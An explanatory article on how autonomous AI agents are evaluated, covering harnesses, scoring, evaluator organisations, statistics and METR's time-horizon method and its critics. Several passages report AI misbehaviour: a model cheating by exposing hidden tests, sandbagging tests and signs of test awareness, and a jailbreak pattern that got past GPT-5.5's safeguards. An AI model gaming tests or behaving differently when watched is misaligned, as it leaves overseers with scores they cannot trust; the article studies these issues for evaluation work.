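# Evaluating autonomous AI agents on long tasks and reporting the results accurately

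## What agent evaluations measure and who runs them

An agent evaluation tests how well an AI system carries out a task that takes many steps. The agent is an AI model, usually a language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that uses tools such as a command line or a web browser and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Tasks range from small repairs that a person would finish in minutes to work that would take a specialist days. Evaluators score the results and publish the scores, which companies, journalists and legislators then repeat, often without the conditions that came with them.

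Testing a language model used to mean giving it a question and having a person or program grade its answer. Agents are harder to test, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains, because they change their surroundings as they work, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. The software that connects the model to its tools also affects the score, sometimes greatly.

### One task from instruction to score

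In an invented but typical example from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, an agent has to repair a security flaw that lets people log in to a program with an empty password field. The evaluator prepares an environment, normally an isolated computer with a copy of the program's code, and writes an instruction that describes the flaw. The evaluator also sets the conditions for success in advance. These include two small test programs, one that tries to log in with an empty password and one that sends no password value. The repaired program must reject both attempts.

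A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control program around the model. The harness sends the model the instruction and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request, such as to open the files that handle logins. The harness opens them, adds their contents to the conversation and calls the model again. Next the model might edit a line, run the program's existing tests, find that one now fails, and edit again. The loop ends when the model submits its work or reaches its limit on time, steps or tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). The transcript is the complete record of the run, including every request, every result and any reasoning the harness saved.

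Programs do most of the scoring in software tasks. In *Implementation*, a guide for people who write tasks for the evaluator METR, every task has a scoring function that takes a submission and returns a score. Task writers also have to test this function, for instance by checking that a finished solution or a deliberately incomplete one gets the expected score. The guide also covers ways to hide information from the agent, which works under an ordinary user account and cannot open the administrator's files. An agent that found the answer in a folder could submit it without any programming skill.

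For the login repair, the evaluator could run only the two tests, or could also search the security log for a blocked login or have a second language model grade the quality of the code against written criteria. Evaluators usually score the state in which the agent left the environment and disregard the agent's own account of it. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent. Its last message may be that the flight is booked, but the score depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

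A score measures how well an agent met conditions that somebody set beforehand. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 failed one airline task because it found a loophole in the booking policy, though Anthropic says the loophole gave the customer a better result than the expected answer would have.

One task is weak evidence of an agent's ability, so evaluators use a task suite, a fixed collection of tasks with their environments and scoring rules. They also run each task several times, since the same agent can pass on one run and fail on the next. The main figure reported is often the share of attempts that passed. METR converts its results into a time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts.

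### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

An agent's capability is what it can do when its instructions, tools and time all favour success, and its propensity is what it tends to do when it has several options. A test of one can provide almost no information about the other, just as a bank clerk's skill with the accounts system is no guide to whether the clerk will steal.

To measure capability, an evaluator tries to bring out the model's best performance, a practice called elicitation. The evaluator gives the model clear instructions and good tools, and removes obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested. One genuine success shows that the agent can do the task at least sometimes, but a failure may only mean that the harness was poor.

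A propensity test, by contrast, has to leave the choice to the agent. If the evaluator tells an agent to delete its activity logs and it does, that is evidence of obedience. To learn whether the agent is inclined to cover its tracks, the evaluator has to build a situation in which deleting the logs is possible and perhaps useful, then count how often the agent does it over many runs. The count depends on details that would hardly matter in a test of skill. METR believes, for example, that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats. A model that recognises the situation as a test may also behave better than it would elsewhere.

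OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tested whether OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose, a behaviour known as sandbagging. Apollo gave the model reason to think that high scores might block its release or lead developers to remove some of its knowledge. The model kept answering correctly. But when Apollo read its reasoning, it found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of these runs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether its aims match those of its developers. It found such signs in 0% of the comparison runs, which did not include the threat. The correct answers are therefore weaker evidence that the model would not sandbag outside a test.

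A single run can produce both kinds of evidence. METR (2026) set out to measure the capability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it considers the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models. The model sometimes cheated on the software tasks. In one case it put code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the hidden tests. A pass rate alone would not separate the skill needed to find such a trick from the tendency to use it when the task forbids it.

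Methods for testing propensity are the less settled of the two. OpenAI's playbook sets aside claims about propensity in a footnote, on the grounds that researchers do not yet understand well enough how the choice of harness affects them. Testing propensity also requires more access. After a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the software platform Hugging Face, METR described what an independent inquiry into such misbehaviour would need. According to the news site The Decoder, investigators would need to be able to run the models and reproduce the behaviour, see complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff. METR estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

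### The organisations that run the tests

Developers test their own models, and a small number of outside organisations test them too. How much outsiders can find out depends on the access the developer gives them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving testers early versions of models before release, versions with fewer safeguards, and in some cases the model's written reasoning. In return, testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they publish.

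METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit known mainly for measuring how long a task agents can complete. METR says it has historically studied what agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to autonomous AI research, and has more recently looked into whether agents might take actions no human intended. It is funded by donations and takes no funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access that they provide. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI supplied the finished model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual restrictions), the raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the harness, and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

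METR usually evaluates models in partnership with their developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of which were partnerships. The other three were of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose developers publish the model files for anyone to download. Evaluators can test such models without permission, but they don't get the developer's help or inside knowledge.

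The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body with a broader scope. It began building its testing team in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the institute wrote before the name change, lists four areas of work: misuse, especially in chemistry, biology and hacking; effects on society; agents that act autonomously in ways that might limit human oversight; and the strength of safeguards. Many of its agent tasks follow a format from hacking contests, in which the agent must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer, so a program can score success with certainty. The institute tests some models before release by arrangement with their developers and adapts its testing to the time available. Quick automated tests take a few days. If they turn up something worrying, specialists follow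 with manual work that can last several weeks. The institute's free testing software, Inspect, is widely used elsewhere, and METR now runs its own suite on it.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which focuses on national security. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued on revised terms. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models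 with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

Outsiders can see little of that work, and recently they have been able to see even less. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, an Associated Press story said that staff of a Commerce Department division were reporting informally to a White House office. PBS News' version of the story, *AP sources* (2026), names the division as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be CAISI under a new name. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the division had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

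Apollo Research focuses more narrowly on sandbagging, deception and scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Such behaviour may show only in a model's reasoning, so Apollo depends on developers for access to that reasoning. OpenAI has given Apollo and METR this access since GPT-5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing power and model performance, mostly tests released models through the interfaces that paying customers use. Its tests cover mathematics, programming and other skills, and it publishes the scores in a public database.

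### Three kinds of claim

OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 describes three kinds of claim that evaluators try to establish, each needing a different set-up. A claim about capability under strong elicitation is about the best a system can do, so the evaluator should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably put together. A comparison is about which of two systems does better under equal conditions, so both need the same tasks, scoring and budget, and either a shared harness or a set of harnesses chosen beforehand. A claim about safeguards is about how well the protections around a model hold up, so the test should include the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could mount.

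Unfortunately, all three can produce the same kind of number. Suppose agent A solves 45 of 100 hacking tasks and agent B solves 30, with the same plain harness and a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt. These results are valid as a comparison. METR uses the same design in its time-horizon work. It applies one task suite, one scoring method and a small set of harnesses to every model in a batch, and when it changed its testing software, it reran models under the new setup.

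A's score of 45% may greatly understate what it can do. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 performed better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier parts of the work to keep relevant details available, a feature that a plain harness may lack. When the UK institute raised the token budget on its own hacking exercises from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. If performance is still rising with the budget, the score is a lower bound on capability. Giving A a harness tuned to its strengths and B a standard one would make A's score a better estimate of its capability, but the comparison between the two models would no longer be fair.

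Suppose the transcripts show that A refused to attempt the task in 20 of its 55 failures. It then succeeded on 45 of the 80 tasks it did attempt, or 56%, so the original figure understates its skill unless the refused tasks were harder. The 20 refusals are evidence only that A's safeguards stop someone who asks once and gives up. A model could refuse every plain request in a task suite and still be vulnerable to a jailbreak. When experts at the UK institute attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards, they found a single pattern of attack that got past the protections on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used OpenAI's own coding agent to build a harness that applied the pattern automatically, turn after turn.

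### How much of a score is luck

A is 15 points ahead of B on these 100 tasks. Another 100 tasks of the same kind would have given somewhat different scores, and a confidence interval expresses how different they might be. For a simple pass rate *p* on *n* separate tasks, the usual approximate 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.45 and *n* = 100, this is about 10 percentage points either way, so A's interval runs from 35% to 55%. "95%" means that if an evaluator repeatedly drew new sets of tasks and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the agent's true pass rate on tasks of that kind.

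To judge whether A and B might be equal, an evaluator should examine the gap between them, not whether their intervals overlap. B's interval, from 21% to 39%, overlaps with A's, but the same arithmetic, treating the two results as independent, puts A's lead between about 2 and 28 points. A is probably better, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. If the suite had held only 20 tasks, with A solving 9 and B solving 6, the percentages would be identical, but the interval for the gap would stretch from 15 points in B's favour to 45 in A's. To halve the width of an interval, an evaluator needs four times as many tasks.

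An interval of this sort reflects only random variation from sampling and treats the scoring rules as fixed. METR's standard rule counts an attempt with cheating as a failure. Under that rule, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, nearly seven times the top of that interval. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement of what the model could do.

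## Timed task suites and the calculation of a time horizon

METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can manage by how long they take people, not how long the model works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. To calculate the time horizon, METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, has the model attempt each task several times, and works out the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

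Evaluators can rate models by how long the tasks they complete take humans, and can keep using that scale when the tests change. A pass rate of 45%, by contrast, means little to someone who has not seen the tasks, and a suite that separates this year's models may be too easy for next year's. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, places models from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to o3 (2025) on the same scale.

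This works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, which is mostly true. In the results of Kwa and colleagues, the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. (On a logarithmic scale, the step from one minute to two minutes is as large as the step from one hour to two hours.) But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as the time a task takes people goes from 2 to 30 minutes.

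### Timing people and scoring agents

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. For the original study, they made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Many of the attempts at longer tasks failed. If tasks that take only seconds are excluded, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts.

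METR discards failed attempts and calculates the geometric mean of the *n* successful times by multiplying them together and taking the *n*th root. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half hours. When there are no successful attempts, a researcher estimates the time, as was done for 21 tasks in the original suite.

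The people METR hires start each task without prior context, as the agent does. METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

METR first runs a model on a small development set to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model independently several times on each task in a larger test set, about eight times in the original study and six in METR's more recent description, for a total of roughly 1,000 runs. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several people review those runs before METR settles the scores. The runs need only about a day in theory, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks because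 the testing software breaks or a task turns out to need repair.

Every attempt is scored as a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only those two outcomes, but others produce a graded score, such as how much faster the agent made a program run. For these, METR sets a threshold meant to represent human performance. On most of the longer tasks, the threshold is the target score that the human participants were also trying to reach. On a few research tasks with a fixed length of eight hours, it is the average score that people achieved in seven to nine hours.

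### The 228 tasks

METR draws its tasks from three collections. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) consists of single steps from a developer's work. HCAST is much more varied and covers software engineering, machine learning and security. RE-Bench is a small set of hard research-engineering problems in machine learning. In January 2026, METR replaced the original suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026).

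| Collection | Human time per task | Tasks in the 2025 suite | Tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST | 1 minute to 30 hours | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | 8 hours | 7 | 5 |
| Total | | 170 | 228 |

One of the shortest tasks, at three seconds, is to pick the shell script from a list of four file names. In a nine-minute task, the agent must find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. In a task of just under an hour, it must write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. In one eight-hour task, the agent must speed up a tool for testing trading strategies without changing what the tool does, aiming for a factor of 30.

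The very short tasks in SWAA are needed to estimate the horizons of old models such as GPT-2, which could do almost nothing that takes a person a minute. A task counts as long only if it is one connected piece of work. METR would treat 1,000 hour-long mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault and the next step depends on what the agent has already tried.

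To make the new suite, METR added 73 HCAST tasks that had passed its quality checks since the first study, removed 15 tasks and revised 53 others. The revisions changed the task definition, the estimate of human time or both. The tasks it removed or revised generally had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. METR also switched to the Inspect software, which made little difference on the new suite. The horizon for o3, for instance, was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with Inspect.

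The most useful change was the increase in tasks of eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. The upper limit of the interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate with the old suite and 2.3 times with the new one. But METR had timed people successfully on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

### From pass rates to a time horizon

METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer. If a task takes people time *t*, the model's predicted chance of completing it is

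*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Each model has its own values of *h* and β. The parameter *h* is the 50% time horizon, because when *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t*/*h* is 1 and *p* is one half whatever the value of β. The parameter β sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. METR writes the same curve as σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is the logistic function.

The same equation gives the horizon at any other success rate. Turning both sides upside down gives 1/*p* = 1 + (*t*/*h*)^β. Subtracting 1 leaves (*t*/*h*)^β = 1/*p* − 1, and solving for *t* gives

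*t* = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

At a success rate of 80%, 1/*p* − 1 is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *h*(1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose two agents both have a 50% horizon of 12 hours, but one has β = 0.6 and the other β = 1. The first agent's 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours, because (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.1. The second agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of 12 hours, or 3 hours.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success, β = 0.6 | Predicted success, β = 1 |
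|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82% | 92% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 75% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% | 20% |

The two agents have the same 50% horizon, but if a user needs an 80% success rate, the second can take on tasks more than twice as long. The first is more likely to succeed only on very long tasks, where both fail more often than not. The gap is much wider at 99%, where the horizons are about 20 seconds for the first agent and 7 minutes for the second. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, nearly all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

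Claude Opus 4.6 is close to the β = 0.6 case. METR put its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and its 80% horizon was a little over an hour. For the models in the original study, the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, which corresponds to β between about 0.8 and 1.

To fit the curve, METR looks for the values of *h* and β under which the model's actual record of passes and fails would have been most probable. If the model passed a share *S* of its attempts at a task, that task contributes

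*S* log *p* + (1 − *S*) log(1 − *p*)

to a total, and METR chooses *h* and β to make the total as large as possible. A task contributes most when the predicted *p* matches the observed *S*. The contribution drops sharply when the model fails something that the curve had marked as almost certain, so a few failures on easy tasks can have a large effect on the fit.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of similar length, not the model's chance of success on each task. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had an estimated horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 passed every attempt on about a third, failed every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

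### Weighting related tasks and estimating the error

METR's task suite has about 80 families of similar tasks, with 1 to 20 tasks in each. If every task counted equally, a model that was good at one kind of task could gain a great deal from a single large family. METR therefore divides each task's contribution to the fit by the square root of the size of its family. In a family of 16, each task counts for a quarter, so the whole family counts for 4, a compromise between 16 under equal weighting and the 1 given to a single-task family.

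Related tasks also complicate the confidence interval. The formula for a simple pass rate assumes that every observation is separate, but an eighth attempt at a task that GPT-5 always passes adds almost no information about other tasks. To allow for this, METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates the effect of having built a different suite:

1. Draw families at random from the existing ones, putting each back after it is drawn, so that some come up twice and others not at all.
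2. Within each chosen family, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each chosen task, draw attempts in the same way.
4. Recalculate the weights, fit the curve again and record the horizon.

After many rounds of this, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons forms the interval. If the estimate depends heavily on a few tasks, it will vary widely between rounds and the interval will be wide. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives an extreme case, Opus 4.6, whose interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. She explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that the model had nearly exhausted it. The longest task takes people less than about 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

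METR has warned on its page since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with Time Horizon 1.1. The bootstrap also treats the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that including the uncertainty in those times would widen the intervals by 14%.

### The trend since 2019

In the original study, the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly 12 doublings, in about six years. Kwa and colleagues estimated the pace by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date for all the leading models of the period. The 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate barely affected the pace.

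This interval is proportionally much narrower than those for single models. If the suite contains many tasks that AI is good at, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope of the trend line stays roughly the same. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the trend more than any particular model's horizon.

They also read a sample of failed runs to see what had changed. Of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed. For o1, a later OpenAI model, the figure was 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, though the tasks it failed were harder. The authors attribute the longer horizons mainly to better reasoning and tool use, greater reliability, and a new ability to recover from mistakes.

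By the end of the original study, o3 lay clearly above the long-run trend line, which suggested that progress had sped up. The recent trend is even steeper in Time Horizon 1.1. The table compares the two suites, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Horizon on the 2025 suite, minutes | Horizon on Time Horizon 1.1, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
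| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

On the new suite, the estimated time horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days (129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161). For those released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. Over the whole period since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, but METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models, which it could not easily run on the new suite. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones. Some of the apparent acceleration between the two versions therefore comes from the choice of tasks.

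Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a time horizon of about 12 hours, more than double that of Opus 4.5. By the time GPT-5.6 Sol was evaluated, the suite could no longer separate the best models, and the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is statistically indistinguishable from the one for Opus 4.6.

METR published a successor on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on skills relevant to AI research. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news outlet The Information that recent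 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between the two recent rates from Time Horizon 1.1 and clearly faster than the seven months in the original study. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. A horizon of one working week is already around 40 hours. These comparisons are loose, because the week on the new suite and the 12 hours on the old one were measured on different sets of tasks. The previous change of suite alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

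Kwa and colleagues extended their original trend and projected that the horizon would reach a month of human work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 40 hours, it would reach that length around mid-2027 if it kept to its recent pace of doubling every 3.6 months. Measuring a horizon that long would require a suite with month-long tasks.

### Other kinds of work

All these horizons are for software, machine learning and security tasks with clear success criteria. To check whether the trend was specific to their suite, Kwa and colleagues repeated the calculation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs taken from real open-source projects. Growth was again exponential but faster, with a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models of the same period. They suspected that this was partly because the human times attached to SWE-bench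 may be too short for the easier repairs.

They also scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent is working. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but performance improved at similar rates on the more and less messy tasks.

When METR extended the method to other domains in July 2025, it found that horizons there also grew exponentially, but from very different starting points. Horizons for visual computer use, in which an agent operates programs through the screen as a person would, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. At that ratio, a model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only about one to three minutes in visual computer use. METR expects horizons to span several orders of magnitude across all economically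 valuable work, so no single number can describe how long a task AI can do.

Some work is hard to place on the scale because no program can check the result. METR included tasks of this sort in its November update. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America connects the weakness to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. The method has worked well in programming and mathematics, where a program can check each answer. It is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where it may take a long time to find out whether a decision was good.

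## How far human times, task choice and curve fitting move the estimate

METR estimated a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, but other reasonable choices would have given quite different figures. Using only the suite's private tasks would have lowered the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. If the model had passed every task that takes people less than 15 minutes, METR's formula would have given a horizon of only 9 hours, despite the better record. Both figures are well inside the published interval of about 5 to 66 hours.

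Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, concludes from problems like these that the graph is beyond repair. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original study, described its limitations in a January 2026 note for METR. Kwa does not mention Witkin but addresses most of his points, though not hourly pay or public solutions. They agree that any one model's horizon is imprecise but disagree about whether the trend can still be trusted.

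### The people METR timed

METR recruited 140 people to attempt its HCAST tasks, mainly through its employees' professional networks, and they made 563 attempts. Witkin calculates that the original study had about three successful attempts per task, some by the same people, and argues that such a group cannot represent software engineers in general, let alone humans.

Estimating a task's length from only three human attempts is less of a problem than it seems. Alexander Barry's March 2026 sensitivity analysis for METR tested how much the results change under other assumptions. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. Averages are more accurate, because in Barry's model the error in the logarithm of the time has a standard deviation of 0.78/√*n* for *n* successful attempts. With three attempts that is 0.45, so 80% of averages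 fall within a factor of e^(1.28 × 0.45), or about 1.8. A task listed at four hours would then usually have a true length between about 2.2 and 7.1 hours. This is a large error for one task, but over many tasks such errors partly cancel.

The "true length" here is the time typical of the kind of people METR hires. If they are all slow for the same reason, hiring more of them won't remove the bias. Witkin's best evidence of this comes from METR, which gave its contractors issues from its own codebase and found that the engineers who maintain the code were 5 to 18 times faster. METR also watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

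If the same gap held across the whole suite, the horizon of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 would correspond to 18 to 64 minutes of a maintainer's time. METR accepts that its human times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project, which is why it compares its tasks to the work of a new employee or freelancer. Kwa adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would also be faster than the people METR hired. The dispute is partly about whose time should be the standard. METR's figure is a reasonable guide for a company that would otherwise give an isolated job to a freelancer, but it could be far too high for a company whose own staff know the code well.

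Witkin also objects to how METR paid people. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, so slower work brought in more money. Anyone who succeeded also got a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time spent on the task, and the fastest person got a bonus of the full hourly rate multiplied by that average. On a task that takes four hours on average, the bonus for being fastest is therefore worth four hours' pay. If someone has no other paid work to do, finishing an hour sooner loses them an hour's pay, which is worthwhile only if it raises their chance of being fastest by at least 25 percentage points. If they can start another METR task straight away, they lose nothing by finishing early. Only a comparison with people on a flat fee would show how much the hourly rate slowed them down.

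Other choices made the human times shorter. METR leaves out attempts where someone gives up, even though a person who quits after six hours would probably have needed longer to finish. Kwa says that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, and that counting such attempts as minimum times would raise the estimated task lengths. In a reanalysis from November 2026, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa also says that using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would raise the average times by about another 25%.

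People, like models, fail more often on longer tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits a success curve for people too and finds the task length up to which a model is more reliable than they are. That length has doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

Much of the difference comes from the relative steepness of the two curves. If the model's curve has steepness β and the human curve a lower steepness β_H, doubling the model's 50% horizon multiplies the crossing point by 2^(β/(β − β_H)). When the human curve is two-thirds as steep, that factor is 8. The result therefore depends heavily on the steepness of the human curve, which is estimated from failures that Kwa considers a poor guide to difficulty.

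### How these errors affect the trend

If every human time were five times too long, every horizon would be too, but the trend would have the same slope. Witkin replies that the error probably grows with task length. An expert can save little time on a three-second task but perhaps several hours on an eight-hour one. Correcting for this would bring the long tasks closer in length to the short ones and make AI progress look slower.

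Kwa replies that task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error of this kind would not change the doubling time much. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If the shortest tasks are listed correctly, the longest are listed at five times their true length, and the error grows steadily in between, the true range is a factor of 2,000, or 11 doublings. A measured doubling time of 7 months would then be 7 × 13.3/11, or about 8.5 months. If the longest tasks were overstated by a factor of 18, the doubling time would be about 10 months. That is considerably slower, but the longest horizons would change far more, falling to an eighteenth of their published values.

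The wide range protects only the long-run trend from errors in the human times. Between February and November 2025, the longest horizon of any Anthropic model rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months. If the human times for five-hour tasks were twice as long as they should be and those for one-hour tasks were correct, only 1.4 doublings would remain, or one every 6.4 months, and most of the apparent acceleration would disappear.

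Kwa concedes this point and credits it to Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR. Most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so if METR consistently overestimated or underestimated their length, it could have misjudged the acceleration in 2025. METR enlarged the suite the same month but still relied on estimates for most tasks of eight hours or more. Barry checked METR's estimates on tasks that people had also completed and found that 80% were within a factor of 4 of the true length. The estimates are therefore a rougher guide than even a single timed attempt, and the check could not include tasks that nobody had finished.

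ErnestScribbler's results mostly support Kwa. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data. If it did, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and horizons have grown faster than the graph shows.

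Witkin is right that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty in the human times. He also says that nobody could calculate a proper interval for those times, because the sample is biased and some people completed several tasks. Repeated measurements of the same person are common in experiments, and a statistical model can allow for them if the data show who did which task. The bias is harder to deal with, because an interval calculated from the times of METR's contractors cannot show how long other engineers would have taken.

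### Public solutions and the choice of tasks

A model may have seen the answer to a task in its training data. Witkin cites METR's figure that about 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. He tried to find out how many of these were in the original time-horizon suite, and could identify 35 of the 46 task families used. Eleven of the 35 consisted of tasks with public solutions, and another ten consisted of tasks that were public but whose solutions were not. If models had memorised some answers, their scores would be too high, by different amounts on different tasks.

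Barry's analysis includes a partial test for memorisation. METR has published the instructions and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks in the current suite, including all five RE-Bench tasks. Removing these tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5% to 10%, some up and some down. If memorisation had been widespread, most horizons should have fallen. However, Barry's count of public HCAST tasks, 28 of 157, is well below 34%, so it may leave out tasks whose solutions are available elsewhere on the internet.

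Opus 4.6 was the exception, with a fall of 40%. Almost all of it came from four RE-Bench tasks that Opus 4.5 had sometimes failed. The average success rate on these tasks rose from 25% for Opus 4.5 to 97% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and Barry found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. RE-Bench tasks require the agent to optimise something, such as the speed of a program, and Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation. Barry therefore thinks the high scores are genuine and that the case shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

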